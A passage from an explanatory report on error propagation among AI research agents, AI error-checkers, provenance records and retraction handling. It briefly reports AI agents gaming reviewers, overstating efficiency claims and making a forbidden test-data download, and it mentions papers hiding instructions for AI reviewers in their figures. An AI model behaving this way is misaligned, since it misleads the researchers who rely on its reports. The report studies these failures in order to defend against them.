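This is surprisingly few, because that agent made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled from its notes. The orchestrator may have left out much of the faulty material. The tracing method could also have missed some inherited errors, because it stopped at the first problem it found. If the orchestrator repeated a false claim and dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure could therefore overstate how many errors were new. The automatic judge also matched the human annotators'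 final verdict on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

Agents made far fewer mistakes when they used one source than when they combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages that search agents copied from a single page had a problem, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in which they summarized several pages. Reviewing earlier work largely means combining sources, so an agent's literature review could introduce errors even if every paper it cites is correct.

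Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator passages from the original web pages instead of another agent's notes. On 50 tasks, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than the standard error on each figure, which is about four points. The second is somewhat stronger evidence that agents do better with the original source than with another agent's account of it.

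### From small teams to a shared archive

All of these experiments involved small teams working on a single task. In an archive, many projects can reuse the same finding, and some may do so months later. So errors could fade from one agent to the next and still multiply across the archive.

In the chains of agents that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, about 29% of claims stayed wrong or became more wrong when the next agent rewrote them. If later projects inherited mistakes at the same rate, errors would tend to die out when three projects reused each wrong finding, but multiply when four did. The 29% comes from agents rewriting answers to textbook questions, so the rate for research findings could be much higher or lower.

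The twelve-week trial with 936 agents resembled automated research much more closely than a three-agent chain does. But its citation chains were no deeper than would be expected by chance, so it provides little evidence about what happens when agents build result upon result for ten or twenty steps. A low error rate in such an archive could mean that agents correct each other well, or just that few of them depend on each other's findings.

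A paper's results need not depend on the work it cites, so even an archive with long citation chains could contain few long chains of results that depend on each other.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported that false proofs had spread through a shared library and that most of the agents using it had not noticed.

Errors are most likely to grow when many agents start from the same wrong finding and have no other source of information about it. This is common in research, where there may be only one paper on a new result. Errors are also more likely to grow when a finding looks authoritative, or when later agents summarize it without looking at the evidence. An archive could easily encourage both by presenting unverified results in the same format as verified ones and showing agents only the text.

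Errors are more likely to fade when only a few agents see them and the others have correct information of their own. The subagents' results in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it also helps if agents can consult the original evidence and are instructed to check what they receive. However, an error can also disappear because an agent deletes the claim while rewriting, which is less useful than finding out whether the claim was true. In research, a deleted claim may be correct, and another agent then has to rediscover it.

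Most of the evidence that errors fade comes from tasks where the right answer was already known to the models or to the people who wrote the questions, while the evidence that errors grow comes mostly from errors that researchers planted where agents were likely to trust them. Natural errors in new research differ from those in both kinds of study. Agents may lack the prior knowledge to correct them, but many will appear in obscure papers that nobody reuses.

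## How well can agents check each other's work?

Checks on a finding range from computer verification of a proof to one language model's opinion of another's paper. The earlier calculations about chains of findings assumed a check that catches 80% of wrong findings. The best AI checkers now do better than that on errors researchers planted in economics papers, and in some areas of mathematics a check can be close to perfect. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Checkers also raise false alarms, and they often miss the same kinds of errors as the authors.

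### A ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight tiers by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass with a false claim. The table shows the five tiers that matter most here, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass shows | How a wrong finding can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The formal statement differs from the claim in the text |
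| Executable test | The program gave the right output on the tested inputs | The test does not cover the claim |
| Physical measurement | This sample had this property | The instruments cannot detect what matters, or the explanation is wrong |
| Human judgment | An expert found no fault | The expert missed it |
| Model opinion | A model found no fault | The model shares the author's blind spot, or the text misled it |

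The ladder ranks checks by how independent they are, not by how many mistakes they find. Experts rank above models because an agent has less influence over them, but they can still be poor checkers. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an experiment in which PhD-level specialists verified claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. Without assistance, they were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the organizers already knew.

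A single paper can also contain claims from several tiers. If an agent fits an equation to experimental data, a test on held-back data can show that the equation predicts well, but not that it is the true physical law, because many other equations may fit the same data.

Checkers can only use what researchers release. The survey found released code for 83% of the 24 research systems it examined, but found the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. It did not test whether the code still runs. The missing traces matter because the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did little better than chance without logs and code.

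Nine of the systems used their results to choose the next experiment. Only one, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, based that choice on an outside check (a physical measurement). Seven relied on an internal score or similar signal, and the survey found no evidence of how the ninth made that choice.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and agents can write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A relatively small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. An author can assume something without proving it, but Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem.

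Another agent can reuse a theorem proved in Lean without trusting its author or understanding the proof, because it can run Lean's proof-checking kernel itself and get the same result. Long chains are also much less of a problem, because even a proof with thousands of steps, once the kernel accepts it, can be wrong only if the kernel has a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, mentions a bug of this kind, but such bugs are a much smaller worry than ordinary mistakes in proofs.

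Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Replacing "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers" looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

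A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. If a mistake in the hypotheses required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

Reading the statement of a formalized theorem can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The relevant definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

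Only the final statement needs this careful reading. A misleading name or description for an intermediate result doesn't invalidate the proof, because the kernel uses only the formal version. The description becomes a problem when another agent finds it in a shared store and relies on it in an ordinary written argument. A store can reduce this risk by returning the formal statement along with the description.

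### The OpenAI manuscripts

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. None of the three it withdrew included any, according to Xena. The same sign error led to all three withdrawals. A complete Lean proof of the result where the error arose would have exposed it, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. They reflect a single mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts have no Lean code, so a mistake in a random manuscript would probably have been in one of those. How Lean works is a better reason to trust the formalized results.

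Some of the Lean code also proves less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and says that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and had not claimed that it proved all their results.

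OpenAI's November proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 has a similar gap. Torres notes that the paper's theorem covers computations that use division, while the Lean version covers only those that do not. An agent that needs the division-free result can rely on Lean's kernel, but one that needs the full theorem also has to rely on the written argument. A store should therefore attach the label "checked in Lean" to the exact statement that Lean verified, not to the whole paper.

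Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Xena describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic. This is a small effort if many later projects use the theorem, but it would be hard for every reader to repeat.

### Planted errors in economics and psychology

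Empirical papers have no equivalent of the Lean kernel. To measure how well AI systems check these papers, researchers usually plant known errors in them and count how many a system finds. Recall is the share of errors that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests how well 80 combinations of AI models and settings find research errors, using a classification of errors drawn up for the purpose. It comes from Project APE, which used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, too many to review by hand. The papers evaluate policies such as taxes and subsidies. The first reasoning models, from about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price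 of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure comes from papers with one planted error each. Recall fell when papers had several errors, and many papers by research agents have several. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error in the classification, so a checker could score 99% and still miss a kind it omits.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision separately by having an expert judge the reported errors. They used a different model for this test, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision results do not show how many false alarms come with 99% recall. They also found that the checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding when a human could skip the review.

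Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong and a checker catches 99 of them. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound findings, it rejects 144 in total, 45 of them sound. If it wrongly rejects 30%, the total is 369, 270 of them sound. Only one wrong finding gets through in either case, but the higher false alarm rate causes more sound work to be lost or redone. At the 5% rate, a chain of 100 accepted findings would be entirely sound about 89% of the time, compared with 11% for a checker that caught 80% of the errors and raised no false alarms.

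This assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may not be true. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and none of the models found more than about 21%. Those models are long out of date, and current ones would surely do much better. Still, real errors are a more convincing test than planted ones, because authors and reviewers missed them.

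Missing information may be especially hard to detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A checker can compare a wrong number with other numbers in the paper, but a deleted detail may leave nothing to compare. An agent that runs many experiments and reports only the best one also omits information, and a checker would need the logs to detect this.

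### What makes a reviewer better

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems such as contradictions. The researchers compared twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies and has separate modules that read the cited papers, test equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers.

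| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
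| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the differences between reviewers are more informative than the absolute rates. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

Detailed instructions greatly improved error detection by Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, because it only read each paper and replied. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations, and its detection rate more than doubled.

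One checking agent had access to the cited papers but never downloaded any of them. It caught 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, whereas Skepthical, which has to retrieve the sources, caught 46.7%. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, probably because much of that literature was already in the models' training data. Newly uploaded papers won't be, so the astrophysics result is a better guide to a shared store. Retrieval should be compulsory, because an agent with access to the sources may not open them.

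Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on the original papers to look for false alarms. Excluding the two small models, fewer than 9% of the problems each system reported in astrophysics were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the larger systems.

Only about three of Skepthical's 106 reports in astrophysics were clearly false. However, the researchers used its own mathematics module to judge the mathematical objections, so that part of the test was not independent. The 106 reports also average about seven per unaltered paper, so a store that rejected every paper with a reported problem might accept almost nothing. A useful checker therefore also has to identify which problems would change the result.

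### A disputed audit of astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. The post said that the project had audited 50,000 papers, but most of them got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

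Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the reported errors in papers that Torrey knew. The first concerned a claim that simulations of how galaxies gain heavy elements matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. The AI's proposed correction relied on a calibration method that researchers in the field generally avoid because of its known uncertainty.

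We cannot estimate from a few examples what share of the 872 were false, especially as Torrey chose familiar papers. But the examples do show how false alarms can do harm. Experts had to spend time on each one, and anyone who believed the list would have lost confidence in sound work. In a shared store, an agent might record a false objection as a finding and lead others to abandon a correct result, so objections need checking too.

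AI checks of published mathematics have gone better. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in the proof of a theorem in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. The sample is small, but mathematical objections are often easier to settle than disputes about whether a simulation matches observations well enough.

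A counterexample is particularly useful because a reader can verify it without trusting whoever found it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that AI searches for counterexamples found major errors (ones that required reworking a central claim) in 5.95% of 656 arXiv papers posted before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 posted in August and September. The rate may have dropped because many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. But 1.46% is only two papers, and the earlier rate would have produced about eight, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

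Checkers can also make their objections easier to verify by proposing a correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published machine-learning papers and found that the checker could propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. If a store required every objection to include a counterexample, a corrected calculation or a failing test, other agents would have something specific to check.

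### When author and checker make the same mistake

Suppose an author agent and a checker run on the same model, and the model wrongly treats it as normal to choose the best training run by its test score. The author reports that run, and the checker sees nothing wrong. Giving the checker more time won't help much, because it shares the author's wrong assumption. In a protein-design competition that Torres describes, Yue Shen's team had one agent review the others' work. This helped, but mistakes could still get through because the agents shared assumptions.

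A second checker helps less the more its mistakes match the first's. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If their misses have correlation r, both miss 0.09 + 0.21r. Forecasting agents on the same model showed a correlation of 0.68. At that level, both checkers miss about 23% of errors, so the second adds little.

Combining checkers also combines their false alarms. If two checkers each object to 10% of sound findings independently, rejecting every finding that either objects to would lose 19% of the sound ones. Rejecting only the findings that both object to would cut that loss to 1%, but 51% of the errors would get through. It may be better to let any checker raise an objection and then require evidence for it.

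A checker can differ from the author in several ways, and each helps with different mistakes.

| What changes | Mistakes this can expose | Mistakes that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A different model reads the same files | Mistakes that the author's model tends to overlook | Mistakes common to most models, or missing from the files |
| Someone writes new code from the paper's description | Bugs, and methods that differ from the description | Unrepresentative data or a badly designed experiment |
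| Someone collects new data | Lucky results and quirks of the original data | Bugs in reused code, or the wrong measure |

Changing the model is usually the easiest option. Litvak found that different systems caught partly different errors, so pooling their results raised the total number caught from 71 to 93. But models from different companies are not necessarily independent. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and still shared many of their errors.

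Writing new code from a paper's description is a stronger check than rerunning the original code. In the AgentRxiv paper with the missing temperature setting, an agent that did this would have tried the setting and found that the model did not allow it. The second agent should not see the original code, or it may copy the mistake. Rerunning the original code is not independent in this way, even when it is done for thousands of papers.

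Testing on new data often takes the most resources, but it is the only one of the three options that can show whether a result holds beyond the original sample. The test should use new code where possible, because a bug in the original code that inflates every score would also inflate the scores on the new data.

A checker can also become less independent when an agent keeps revising its work to satisfy it. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that the author then aims to satisfy the reviewer's biases. The agent may learn to use confident phrasing or a familiar structure that earns high scores without making the result more accurate. Repeated submissions can also let errors through by chance. If a checker has an independent 1% chance of passing each wrong version and an agent submits twenty, at least one will pass 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A store can limit these problems by recording every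 submission and using a checker that the agent has not practised on to decide what gets in.

Authors can also try to manipulate a checker. Torres mentions published papers whose figures contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive assessments.

### Is validation becoming the bottleneck?

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas abundant, while testing them often remains slow and expensive. For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford used DeepMind's Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three drugs, and Peltz picked two others. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis, while neither of Peltz's showed any benefit. Reading alone could not have shown which drugs would work.

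Automated laboratories could help, and DeepMind is investing in them. But they are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow. DeepMind says the gap between proposing and validating is therefore widening in most disciplines.

The argument is less convincing for checks that need only a paper's files. Project APE found that the price of checking had fallen steeply, so AI reviewers may be able to keep up with AI authors there. Mathematics and computer science are also partial exceptions, because a computer can run many of the tests. In mathematics, though, people may not understand results as fast as computers verify them, a problem DeepMind's Thang Luong calls "proof indigestion". Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, exists only in Lean, and Torres reports that mathematicians are organizing a public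 project to make it readable. Agents can reuse the theorem in the meantime, but the ideas behind it will be harder to apply elsewhere until someone has worked them out.

The bottleneck in checking is most serious where a check requires new measurements. If agents propose ten times as many drug candidates while laboratories only double their capacity, the share that laboratories can test will fall to a fifth of what it was. Agents searching their shared store of results will then find mostly untested candidates, and waiting for a test will be much slower than building on a candidate without one.

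## How can a shared store record what each finding rests on?

Agents that build on untested results need a way to trace those results later. Suppose a research agent's paper reports 76.4% accuracy on 500 problems. To trace that number, a reader has to know which versions of the problems and the code the agent used, which run of the code produced the number, which model the agent called and with what settings, and which earlier findings the work relied on. Together, these details are the finding's provenance.

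Each entry has to identify one exact version, because "the current code" may mean something different next week. A store can do this with a content hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The entry also needs to describe the software environment. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) cites a study in which only 12% of the R scripts in a public research archive ran without errors. The most common causes of failure were missing files, library versions and folder paths.

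A shared store should record the settings from the run itself rather than from the author's description. A record of the actual model calls would have exposed the missing temperature setting in the AgentRxiv paper.

### Tracing one accuracy figure

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common vocabulary for provenance. In *PROV-DM* (2013), Moreau and Missier define an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or an idea. An activity, such as a program run, takes place over time and acts on entities. An agent, such as a person, an organization or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can be derived from another. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to cover AI agents' interactions within a workflow.

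The table traces the 76.4% figure, using a simplified form of the standard's notation.

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(run17, problems-v2)` | Run 17 used version 2 of the 500 problems |
| `used(run17, code-a41f)` | It executed this exact version of the code |
| `used(run17, model-settings-3)` | It called the model named in this file, with these settings |
| `used(run17, finding9)` | It used a prompt from an earlier finding |
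| `wasAssociatedWith(run17, agentB)` | Agent B carried out the run |
| `wasGeneratedBy(results17, run17)` | The run produced a results file showing 382 correct answers |
| `wasDerivedFrom(accuracy-claim, results17)` | The paper's 76.4% comes from that file (382 / 500) |

Anyone who doubts the figure can start at the bottom row and work back to the results file, the run, and the data and code behind it.

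A revised document counts as a new entity in PROV (Gil and Miles, *PROV Model Primer*, 2013), so a link should point to the version of a finding that an agent read. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that otherwise arises when someone edits a claim after a person has approved it. The evidence and the approval still refer to the old wording, so the new claim looks better supported than it is, even though every record is genuine.

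Using something does not always mean deriving a result from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the finished painting is not derived from that paint. A store that treated every file an agent opened as a source would likewise list files that the finding does not rest on.

A finding can derive from an earlier one without depending on it. PCC+ took its idea from an earlier AgentRxiv paper, but its own accuracy did not depend on that paper's. PROV lets users choose their own labels for the role an entity played in an activity. A store could define roles such as "idea", "comparison figure" and "assumption" to separate borrowed ideas from results that a later claim relies on.

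*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, points out that PROV also has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. To judge support, someone has to compare the content of the evidence with the claim, and knowing how an agent produced them isn't enough to do that.

### Logs and links

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditing requires claim-level evidence links, which connect a statement in a paper to the particular result that supports it. In its view, a log of everything an agent did, such as its searches, commands and edits, is not enough on its own.

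One example is a project by the original AI Scientist that aimed to reduce the computing cost of training neural networks. The new method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but its paper still claimed better efficiency, mainly because accuracy had improved. The logs recorded what the agent had run but not why it treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened. A link from the efficiency claim to the accuracy results would have quickly shown that the agent was relying on the wrong measure.

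Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

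For example, if eight of a report's ten claims have a complete path to a source, coverage is 80%. If nine of its twelve citations point to sources that support the claims, soundness is 75%. A report with 100% coverage could still be misleading, because the cited sources might not support its claims.

Rasheed and colleagues respond to the common objection that such detailed records take too much work to maintain. They argue that manual checking can take more work than producing the research, while software can check a graph of links in milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for finding missing links, but deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder, and the person or model that decides can be wrong.

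### Real numbers from the wrong source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often numbers were attributed to the wrong source. They labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the agent-written papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of those results to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but were misattributed. In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was really a standard deviation from a different run.

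Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no source for the other six numbers. These may not be fabrications, because an agent can compute a number without saving it or quote one from another paper. The sample included extra claims that an automatic checker had already certified. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real numbers from the wrong source.

Searching a project's files for the reported number misses most unsupported claims. In two samples, 87% and 95% of them passed this check. A project can generate thousands of numbers, so a wrong one will often match something. When the researchers deliberately changed numbers, 88% of the altered versions still matched an entry in the files.

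Their checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching entries in the results files. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words labelling an entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels, which overlap with almost anything. If a claim has nine words around it and an entry's label has four words, three of them shared, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. A claim has to score at least 0.12.

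The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than every decoy. This guards against numbers that match a plausible label by coincidence.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. According to the human label, the number did come from the wrong source.

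| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number alone | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the best matches | 95% | 36% |

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. It would certify a smaller share of a typical paper, about 23%, because the sample included extra certified claims.

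An uncertified claim may still be true. Of the 126 results that the checker did not certify, 80 were traceable. The checker missed some of these because a sentence contained so many numbers that its words matched no single entry well, or because neighbouring results had nearly identical labels. A store that rejected every uncertified claim would therefore discard more traceable results than untraceable ones. It would do better to let the checker certify what it can and use a language model to sort the rest for human review.

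Misattributions may be easier to prevent than to detect. Agents could insert numbers into their papers directly from the results files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would remove most of the misattributions they saw.

### Auditing three agents' records

How a system organizes its records also affects how many errors an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research system that saves a checkpoint for every task its main agent assigns. Each checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. The system also stores the code in Git and labels every change with the task that led to it.

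Queen and colleagues compared these records with those of two other systems that had worked on the same problem, classifying variable stars. Kosmos, another AI research system, provided 50 packages of notebooks, notes and outputs. A general coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and figures. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections, then asked an AI auditor to find the corrupted claims.

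An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so catching 24 of 25 corrupted claims with one false alarm would give 0.96. Scores were lower with the other systems' records, and weaker auditors lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's. With only the reports, scores were between 0.135 and 0.315. They were this low partly because an auditor that sensibly answered "uncertain" got no credit for catching an error.

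The missed errors show why organization matters. The coding agent's original report included a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Queen and colleagues removed this warning, and all three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In Kosmos's records, only three of six auditors noticed that the report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The relevant summary pointed to another file instead of giving the correct figure.

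This supports the case for organized records but suggests that Rasheed and colleagues are too dismissive of logs, because even the coding agent's unstructured folder helped auditors more than the report alone. DiscoveryAgent's designers ran the comparison themselves, and the corrupted claims were not equally difficult for every system, although DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after they adjusted for difficulty. The test measured only whether auditors could tell that a report contradicted its records.

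Queen and colleagues then gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. The four who had an audit agent and the full records found 3.5 errors each on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. However, the second group could not use AI tools, so much of the difference may have come from the AI help rather than the records.

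The records also helped with a real mistake. An audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a forbidden download of test data and identified the round when it happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of the previous round and continued with tighter restrictions. Similar links between projects would help a store identify which later findings a withdrawal affects.

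### Missing records and bad experiments

People and agents leave different gaps in their records. Penkov and Shen audited a materials laboratory's electronic notebook and traced 26 numbers that people had entered by hand. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One coating was recorded as 319.4 metres thick. In another case, the notebook listed a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but rereading the file gave 8.97. The database didn't show whether the file, the software or the choice of measurement had changed.

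Agents in the same laboratory named their sources more carefully, but in ordinary text. One agent attached 397 files and left the table for numerical results empty. Its numbers matched the files in spot checks, but software could not easily trace the numbers to the files. Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook so that each number had its own fields for the source file, the version of the extraction software, and any formula or manual selection. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored number matched when the software extracted it again.

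A record can look complete and still be inaccurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a provenance graph does not guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran. The risk is greater if the agent writes the record, since it could repeat the mistakes in its paper. The record would be more reliable if the software that launches the run automatically saved its inputs and outputs.

Keeping everything can require a lot of storage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not check 33 of the benchmark's 135 papers, mostly because the files exceeded their 10-gigabyte storage limit or took too long to process. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a system for packaging research sessions, notes that readers need relationships they can locate to inspect work, and that they also need the inputs and runtime conditions to reuse a computation. A store could therefore keep the links permanently,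 since they are small, and keep the largest files longest for findings that others reuse.

Even perfect provenance cannot fix a flawed experiment. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes several levels of checks, the highest of which requires trusted outsiders to confirm publicly that they regenerated a result with several agents. It warns that corrupt observations, conceptual misunderstandings and identical bugs can remain even at that level.

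DiscoveryAgent made a conceptual mistake of this sort in a study of immune cells. It needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related, although those letters do not indicate shared ancestry. The records showed exactly what the agent had done, but an audit found the mistake only after the agent had drawn its conclusions for that round.

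## What should happen to later findings when an earlier one is withdrawn?

When a journal retracts a paper, it puts a notice on that paper but usually does nothing about the papers that relied on it. Their authors and readers have to notice the retraction and work out what it changes, and most don't. A shared store with good records of dependencies could do much of this automatically, but it would need a rule for deciding which later findings still stand.

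### How retracted papers stay in use

In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2022), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Scandals are an exception. An analysis they cite found that 72% of citations between 2011 and 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction.

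A clear retraction notice isn't enough to stop researchers from citing a paper favorably. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, looked at 238 documents that cited papers retracted in 2014. The vast majority of citations were positive, although the publisher's website clearly marked the papers as retracted. Some citing researchers may have saved a copy before the notice appeared, or copied the reference from another paper.

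Journals also tend to issue notices late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes 172 papers that researchers had reported to journals over integrity concerns. Where the journals acted, they issued notices an average of five years after publication. Citations to the papers peaked after about four to five years, so the notices probably came too late to prevent much of the damage.

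Wikipedia is closer to a shared store, because anyone can correct an entry immediately. Yet when a journal retracted a paper that Wikipedia already cited, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors had added about a fifth of the study's 1,181 citations after the retraction, with no warning to readers.

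A paper can cite a retracted result without depending on it. Meta-analyses provide better evidence of dependence, because researchers can remove the retracted data and recalculate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did this for 3,902 meta-analyses that included retracted clinical trials.

| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
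|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these happened | 20.6% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Pooled data from 19 trials showed 36% more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron, another anti-nausea drug. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained and the difference disappeared. But about four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results, usually because other trials supported the same conclusion. Small meta-analyses were more likely to change. A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues, summarised by GPnotebook, found that significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses.

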